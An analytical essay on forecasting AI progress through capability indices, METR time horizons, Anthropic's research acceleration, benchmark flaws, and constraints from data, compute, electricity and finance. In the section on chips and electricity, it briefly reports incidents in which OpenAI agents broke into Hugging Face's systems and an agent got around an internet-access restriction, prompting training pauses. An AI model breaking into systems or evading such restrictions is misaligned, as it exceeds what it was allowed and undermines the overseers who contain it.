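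Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, because a break in a trend chosen by eye may not be real. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

The score of 167 may no longer be the record, since thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, which an average of test scores can easily hide. The straight ECI trend also deserves some suspicion, because dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that the index may be biased towards straight lines, as people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

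### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and uses the time people took as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

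| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to GPT-5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected its modelling and lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. The horizon grew at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months.

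Estimates of how fast METR's time horizons are growing depend on the period measured. METR originally found a doubling every seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* reported a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about 17 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* used the same update to estimate tenfold annual growth. Several later readings support a doubling every four months, or eightfold annual growth. The rate has clearly risen, but a forecast that assumes 17 times a year would be about double one that assumes eight after one year, and more than four times as high after two.

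METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos Preview. METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it had few very long ones. If the estimate depended on five such tasks and b was 1, passing three instead of two would raise the odds of success from 2:3 to 3:2 and more than double the estimated horizon.

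METR responded with a new set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The difficulty of these tasks is partly an estimate, because paying enough people to spend weeks on a task is expensive. This makes the measurements less certain on the long tasks needed to test more capable models.

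Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to the 50% success rate because few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. The choice of success rate does make a big difference to the length of the horizon. METR's chart puts Mythos Preview's horizon at an 80% success rate at about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, b is 1, and the same curve gives a horizon of 1.8 hours at 90% and only about 10 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure goes well beyond what the data can support, but it shows that the 16-hour horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right.

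Marcus's objection weakens the trend less. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), finds that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months. Models can do tasks of a given length with 80% reliability later than with 50% reliability, but only months later if the trend holds. For example, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind, or about eight months.

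### The program around the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the program that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. The puzzles come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them, but at the launch in March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

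The foundation uses its Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. On that harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored more than double that, 62.7%, in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the software.

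A forecaster who compared the March score with the 99.9% would mistake better software for a better model, so a trend line should use the same harness throughout. The higher figure still matters, because customers use models with whatever software works best. Low scores may also reflect a poor harness rather than a missing ability.

### METR's study of Anthropic

All these figures describe released models, while developers use stronger ones internally. Anthropic let outsiders examine its private records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October.

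thezvi, which quotes the study at length, lists what they saw. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, and it didn't test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

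*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that either the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

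#### A jump or a steeper slope

A forecast depends on the shape of the rise. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The unreleased models strengthen METR's argument. Mowshowitz thinks one could still have defended a single jump from the public models alone, but Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

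On dprkay's reading of the chart, AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. If the recent gain were a single jump and Anthropic returned to 15 points a year, its score after another year would be 14 points lower than if the faster rate continued. Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon would be about seven times as long if the faster rate continued.

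In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and ordinary ECI scores show this too. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

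The best ECI score across the industry rose at nearly the same rate before and after GPT-5's release, which fits this account. METR's view deserves extra weight because it saw private evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but the public data can't show which explanation is right. Results over the next year might. If Anthropic's faster progress came from a late gain from reasoning, it should continue at a steady new rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make that rate increase again.

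#### How much of it is AI's own help

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If that is right and progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

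In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. Suppose half the time on a project goes on a researcher's own work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If the researcher's work takes a twelfth as long and the waiting time doesn't change, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

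METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and producing the old rate of progress. But a forecast based on compute alone would have predicted a gain of about 15 AECI points a year, and the company gained nearly twice that. Roughly half of the recent gain is therefore beyond what a compute scaling law predicts.

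Better methods, more staff, more experiments and a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning could all have contributed to the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This conflicts with METR's 80% only in part, because money spent on AI agents counts both as an input and as help from AI. Progress depends less on ever larger training runs than the simple argument from scaling laws suggests, but research is also harder to forecast than the number of chips.

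#### What outsiders can't check

METR says it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but that its view changed several times as it received more information. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said a full account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

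In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The exact figure is uncertain, but the two estimates are close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

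### Mathematics beyond the benchmarks

In mathematics, models now solve nearly all the benchmark problems and are being tested on questions that nobody had answered. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. Open problems are a better test in one way, because their answers can't have been in a model's training text.

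thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The reported proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the previous ones. Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

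A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a persuasive manuscript. The checker is as reliable on line 10 million as on line 1, so length alone is no reason for doubt. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that it doesn't exploit a fault in the checker. These checks take far less work than refereeing the argument, and outsiders can do them with a copy of the file.

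Mowshowitz treats the result as established, but he names no one outside Anthropic in his summary who has made these checks. He also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is astonished by the recent run of proofs, but that reaction does not verify the result. Until independent mathematicians report that they have run the proof and inspected its statement, the result is best described as a machine-checked proof announced by its developer.

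OpenAI's results vary more in how well they have been checked. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 have been confirmed. Even a few correct proofs of hard open problems would show that these models can do more than repeat known mathematics.

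The results support only a narrower conclusion about other fields, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can check a mathematical answer, but not most of what a doctor or a manager does.

### Benchmarks against ordinary work

Some benchmarks are bad tests even of what they are meant to measure. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software faults, and tests check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about one in six of the whole benchmark. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so changes in scores may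 understate or overstate progress.

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, objects more broadly that its tasks are unrealistic. A task with clear instructions and automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes a job hard, such as working out what the client wants. METR accepts part of this. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up at Anthropic might be limited to well-specified tasks.

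METR's November tasks tested the gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America relays the explanation that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can define success or it takes a long time to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

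Data from inside OpenAI show the same pattern in everyday work. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He puts the figure for Google at about 9 minutes. The time horizons that forecasters derive from ECI scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

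Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a company's own specialist might finish the same job up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at three hours could therefore take a specialist at OpenAI 18 minutes. Even after correcting for a full factor of ten, the real tasks would still be about three to four times shorter than predicted, so Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate the models' abilities.

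His claim about the trend is less secure. In September, Naam read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat. He now says that the 80% horizon grew from June to October, but far more slowly than forecasts implied. The newer data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show large gains on longer tasks:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
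| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. This roughly matches METR's trend or is a little slower. The estimates are OpenAI's own, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but they are still evidence of improvement.

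Both findings can be true, because reliability on short tasks may improve slowly while success on long tasks rises fast. Abilities also vary a lot within a single job, so a person who hands over a whole project will notice the weakest ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running models.

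### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores a year ahead. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and Chinchilla reached about 67.5%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

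Specialists who follow the models closely and take rapid progress seriously made the same mistake about research speed. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Forecasts about ordinary work, unlike those about tests, have tended to expect too much. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, models can by now do software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than a hundred times the length of the real research tasks that models can complete. Yet Mowshowitz judges that progress is several months ahead of the same scenario, based on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Anyone who scores a forecast of AI progress therefore has to decide first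 whether it was about the work models can do or about how much faster they are being improved.

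## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

Scaling laws predict lower loss only if effective compute keeps growing, through more computation, better methods or both. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. But GPT-5 and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that trend implies.

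Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers have used much of it to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI also estimates that the final training runs of released models took only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer can therefore make its next run much larger by taking chips from other work, but not indefinitely. If a run grows fivefold a year while capacity grows 3.3-fold, a run that starts with a tenth of the world's AI chips will need all of them after about five and a half years.

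### Better algorithms

By most estimates, which vary widely, better methods have contributed nearly as much as extra chips. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The 2024 study behind this figure, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gave a range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

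Earlier work implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much less progress in small models. Its tests of the main innovations on these models, plus estimates for the rest, accounted for a factor of less than 100, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the difference came from the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

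The advantage grows with compute because the exponents differ. Suppose an old design's reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.10, a new design's to compute to the power −0.15, and the two losses are equal at some small amount of compute. With 100 times that amount, the new design reaches a loss for which the old one needs 1,000 times, so the new design is ten times as efficient. With 10,000 times the starting amount, it is a hundred times as efficient. A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress doesn't show this dependence on scale. Developers who stop enlarging their runs also give up part of the gain counted in that figure as algorithmic progress.

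The estimates also differ because some studies measure loss on a fixed test text and others measure benchmark scores. Loss on a fixed text misses most of the gains from better training data and post-training, which benchmark scores include. A factor of three a year is a reasonable middle value, but 1.5 and 4 are both defensible.

### Text

In 2022, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI warned in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use them all sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate was higher partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training data, and partly because it allowed for training on the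 same text several times.

Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20 × N), the formula C = 6 × N × D means that a run using D tokens takes 0.3 × D² operations. That stock of 300 trillion tokens is therefore enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 27 times the 10^27 once expected for GPT-5. Starting from 10^27, a developer would reach the limit in two years if the compute per run grew fivefold a year, and in nearly five years if it doubled annually. Many developers train smaller models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule advises, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at a tenth of the compute.

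Training a model on the same text more than once helps, but each repeat adds less than the one before. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted a formula for this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). By their formula, four passes through a text are worth about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.6 times as much. The formula puts the limit at about 16 times as much, however many passes the model makes.

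Developers also train on text that models write. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the output of the last, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text in the mix. Training on rewritten text can be better than repeating the original. When the Chinese company Moonshot developed Kimi K2 in 2025, it compared training ten times on the same passages with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8% with repetition and 28.9% with rewriting. Rewriting adds few facts, so it extends the supply of human text but doesn't replace it. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results, models can produce new material worth training on.

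OpenAI's and Anthropic's models' losses on the texts these companies use as tests fell faster in 2026, the first year in which text might run out, according to the revised study. A shortage of text had evidently not stopped progress by then, at least on those tests. It may still slow progress in subjects where nobody can check a model's writing automatically.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Revenue overstates growth in the number of chips if prices rise and understates growth in compute if chips get faster, but a doubling gives little reason to think that the supply of chips has stopped growing.

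Memory is the tighter constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and they need two years or more to build a new factory. The AI boom has already raised memory prices for other buyers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech's best quarters are over*, Intel's chief executive blamed expensive and scarce memory for weak sales of personal computers, and didn't predict when the shortage would end. When memory is short, some of developers' spending goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to a shortage because chips must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory to generate each solution. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, four fifths of the chips were generating solutions.

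Electricity doesn't yet prevent larger training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and does 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could complete a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations in a hundred days. Most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so this run would be at least about 40 times as large as theirs.

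Epoch AI estimates that chips do about 40% more work per unit of electricity each year. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, the power needed for a run of fixed length would therefore have to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The table starts from a run that uses all of Colossus 2.

| Years from now | Power if compute grows fivefold a year | Power if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
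| 0 | 0.9 gigawatts | 0.9 gigawatts |
| 1 | 3.4 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| 2 | 12 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
| 3 | 43 gigawatts | 2.8 gigawatts |

Forty-three gigawatts is close to a tenth of average US electricity consumption. A developer could spread a training run over several sites or let it last longer to delay the problem by about a year. Doubling each year looks feasible for the rest of the decade, though politics could make it harder. Data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses, according to research that Croucher cites, and this has turned many people against them.

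Developers can also choose to leave compute unused. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, as it reported in *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when an agent got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and in November he delayed Anthropic's next pretraining run. Short pauses have little effect on a forecast. If reducible loss is falling by a third a year, a six-week delay leaves it about 5% higher than it would have been, and the developer keeps its chips.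 An enforced agreement not to go below a certain loss would matter much more, because developers would have to stop at that level however much compute they had.

### Money

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, pay for most of this. S&P Global expects the capital expenditure of the five largest (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) to reach about $750 billion in 2026, or 38% of their revenue, and $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. That would be growth of about 10% a year after 2026, compared with the 77% increase that four of the five had planned for 2026, by a count that Tom's Hardware reported. Forecasts that the European Central Bank (ECB) cites are higher, at about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, but if that total starts in 2026, they also imply much slower growth than this year's.

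Most American hyperscalers no longer earn enough cash to pay for their investment plans. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 found that their free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital expenditure, had turned negative that year. Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42 billion with its third-quarter results, according to the Los Angeles Times, and still plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Kommersant's *ЕЦБ предупредил об угрозе долгового пузыря на рынке искусственного интеллекта* says that the ECB expects most hyperscalers to make losses until 2028. "Losses" is probably a misreading of negative cash flow, since S&P found that the hyperscalers' net income was rising. A company pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates its profit, so it can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative.

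Debt fills the gap, as Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected in January in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. S&P counted $115 billion of direct borrowing by American hyperscalers in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. By November, the hyperscalers had issued over $200 billion of bonds in the American market alone, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The Federal Reserve counts more than the hyperscalers' own bonds and puts this year's debt financing of advanced computing capacity at about $680 billion, according to *Festen slut enligt ECB* in Dagens PS.

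Even these sums leave out most of what the companies have promised to pay. In *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how a hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. American accounting rules don't require the hyperscaler to record a lease as a liability until the building comes into use. For Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a joint venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

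The ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments by mid-2026, well above the liabilities they record. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* puts the total at $4.5 trillion, 287% higher than in 2025. The Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Neither total measures how much new computing capacity is coming. The ECB's list includes both Anthropic and the cloud companies that supply it, so one data centre can be counted twice, first as Anthropic's commitment to a cloud company and again as the cloud company's commitment to the data centre's owner.

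Raffel doubts that anyone should keep paying for larger models. He compares language models to airliners, which stopped getting faster because supersonic flight cost more than passengers thought it was worth, and argues that smaller models are already good enough for many jobs. He writes that training costs are rising about fivefold a year, but this looks like Epoch AI's figure for compute. A 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, also with Epoch AI, found that the cost of training frontier models had risen 2.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's training costs started at the $10 billion Raffel gives and grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach $138 billion in three years, which is very expensive but imaginable. If they grew fivefold a year, they would reach $1.25 trillion, more than the capital expenditure S&P expects from all five hyperscalers together in 2029.

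His argument about good-enough models is strongest where customers have simple needs, and it matters for frontier funding even if he is wrong about frontier models. Algorithms that make a given ability cheaper also help rivals undercut the leading companies. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* reports that the ECB lists competition from cheaper models among the things that could disappoint investors. Better methods can therefore raise effective compute while reducing the profits that were expected to pay for more chips.

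### From share prices to training runs

A fall in a company's share price affects AI models only if it changes how much money the company can raise or how much its managers are willing to spend. The fall itself leaves the company's cash and chips unchanged.

Share prices affect funding most directly for companies that sell new shares to raise money. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5% of itself, but if its value halves, it has to sell about 10% to raise the same amount. This matters more for AI developers and smaller cloud companies than for hyperscalers, which rely mainly on their own earnings and on debt. New listings have become a large source of funds. Realtid reports an ECB estimate that American companies will raise about $212 billion by going public in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025.

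Lenders respond to share prices too. When a company's shares fall because investors expect lower profits, lenders have less reason to think they will be repaid, so they demand a wider credit spread, the extra interest a company pays above the rate on a safe government bond. According to Realtid, spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have already widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-dated bonds. The hyperscalers' own heavy borrowing is another cause. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that it had raised their costs.

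When capital costs more, a data centre must earn more each year to pay for itself. The table shows the yearly payment needed to recover a $100 investment over the asset's life, at two required rates of return.

| Asset | Assumed life | Yearly payment at 6% | Yearly payment at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 years | $23.70 | $26.40 | 11% |
| Building and power supply | 20 years | $8.70 | $11.70 | 35% |

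Even this large rise in the required return adds only 11% to the yearly cost of chips, because most of that cost goes to replacing chips that soon wear out or become obsolete. A company that expects high profits from a training run won't cancel it because chips cost 11% more. The effect is greater on new buildings, and greater still if lenders refuse to lend or managers stop expecting the revenue.

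Several features of the current boom could turn a modest rise in costs into a shortage of money. Chipmakers often finance their customers, so some of the demand for chips would disappear if that financing stopped. Nvidia, which has backed loans for its customers' data centres, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, according to Croucher. Cloud companies also borrow against contracts with AI developers, such as Oracle's $300 billion deal with OpenAI, so doubts about a developer can raise its supplier's borrowing costs. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, credit ratings will fall and commitments that are now hidden will gradually appear on balance sheets as debt.

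Companies would then cut their spending plans, order fewer chips and start fewer buildings. With less new capacity, developers would have to make their later training runs smaller than planned, run fewer experiments, or serve fewer customers. None of these steps is certain. Amazon announced its higher spending for 2027 along with results that disappointed investors, and a company that fears losing to a rival may accept poor returns for years. Even the ECB acknowledges that the hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations.

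### How long the effect takes

Managers usually revise spending plans when they report quarterly results, so a sharp fall in share prices might change those plans within six months. Construction already under way would change more slowly, because companies rarely abandon a data centre after spending most of the money. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one-gigawatt data centres take from about one year to more than three to build. If plans change within six months, projects under way take one to two years to finish, and a model takes about six months to train and release, a fall in share prices would begin to affect new models after roughly one and a half to three years. On this estimate, the models released in 2027 will depend mostly on decisions made before November 2026.

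Contracts lengthen the delay. Protos reports that the Federal Reserve's total includes over $1 trillion of signed leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB conference, adds that much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can't face a sudden run as a bank can. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, a large private lender. His example is a data centre with a useful life of 20 years, but the ECB worries that many of the debts will outlast the chips. A patient lender may leave its money in an existing building but still refuse to pay for the next set of chips.

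The installed stock of compute also keeps growing after spending stops rising. Suppose companies have spent 77% more each year, and each dollar has bought 40% more compute than the year before. Their annual purchases of compute and their total stock have then both grown about 2.5-fold a year. If spending freezes, the stock still grows by 84% in the next year, because a year's purchases of better chips are large compared with everything bought earlier. If spending halves, the stock grows by 42%. This calculation ignores chips that companies retire, but it shows that compute can keep growing rapidly for some time while the market declines.

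Some effects could come much sooner. A developer that rents its chips and has failed to raise money might miss a payment within months, or switch chips from training models to serving paying customers within days. If it went bankrupt, another company could rent the chips for less. Croucher recalls that many of the companies that built networks during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s failed, but demand eventually caught up with what they had built. Their optical fibre was still useful when that demand arrived years later, whereas an AI chip that stands idle for three years loses most of its value.

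### What slower growth would cost

Under the published Chinchilla constants, reducible loss varies roughly as effective compute to the power −0.15. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 3, effective compute grows 15-fold and reducible loss falls by about 33% a year (15^−0.15 is 0.67). If physical compute only doubles each year, with the same algorithmic gain, effective compute grows sixfold and reducible loss falls by about 24% (6^−0.15 is 0.76).

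Cutting the growth of physical compute from fivefold to twofold a year would therefore slow the decline in reducible loss but not stop it. After three years, 30% of the original reducible loss would remain with fivefold growth and 45% with twofold growth. Halving the loss would take 2.6 years instead of 1.7.

The next table gives the yearly fall in reducible loss for the whole range of algorithmic estimates.

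| Growth in physical compute | Algorithms 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 26% | 33% | 36% |
| Twofold | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| None | 6% | 15% | 19% |

Doubling compute with fast algorithmic progress gives about the same result as increasing it fivefold with slow progress. So even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips companies would install could misjudge the loss by as much as a market-driven slowdown would change it. The bottom row is an extreme case, because the stock of chips would grow even after a deep cut in spending.

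The exponent comes from models far smaller than today's, and a shortage of text could make loss fall more slowly than any figure in the table implies. The table also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning need chips too, and a developer without enough chips might cut back on both to protect its pretraining run. That would make the finished model worse without changing its pretraining loss.

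The most serious simplification is treating physical compute and algorithmic progress as independent. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, and they have to test promising ones at a large scale because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. If cutting the growth of physical compute to twofold a year also reduced the algorithmic factor from 3 to 2, effective compute would grow fourfold a year instead of sixfold, and reducible loss would fall by 19% instead of 24%. AI could counteract this by helping researchers find more improvements per experiment, though it runs on the same scarce chips.

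## What moves a share price

A fall in share prices can slow AI development by making money harder to raise, but only after a delay. The fall could help forecasters much sooner if it showed that investors had noticed a problem with the models. Whether it shows that depends on what else affects share prices.

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value later payments less than immediate ones, so they convert each future payment into a value today with a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At 8%, $108 due in a year is worth $100 now. If a company will pay its shareholders an amount D next year, the payment grows at a rate g every year after that, and the discount rate is r, the values of all the payments add up to

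price = D / (r − g)

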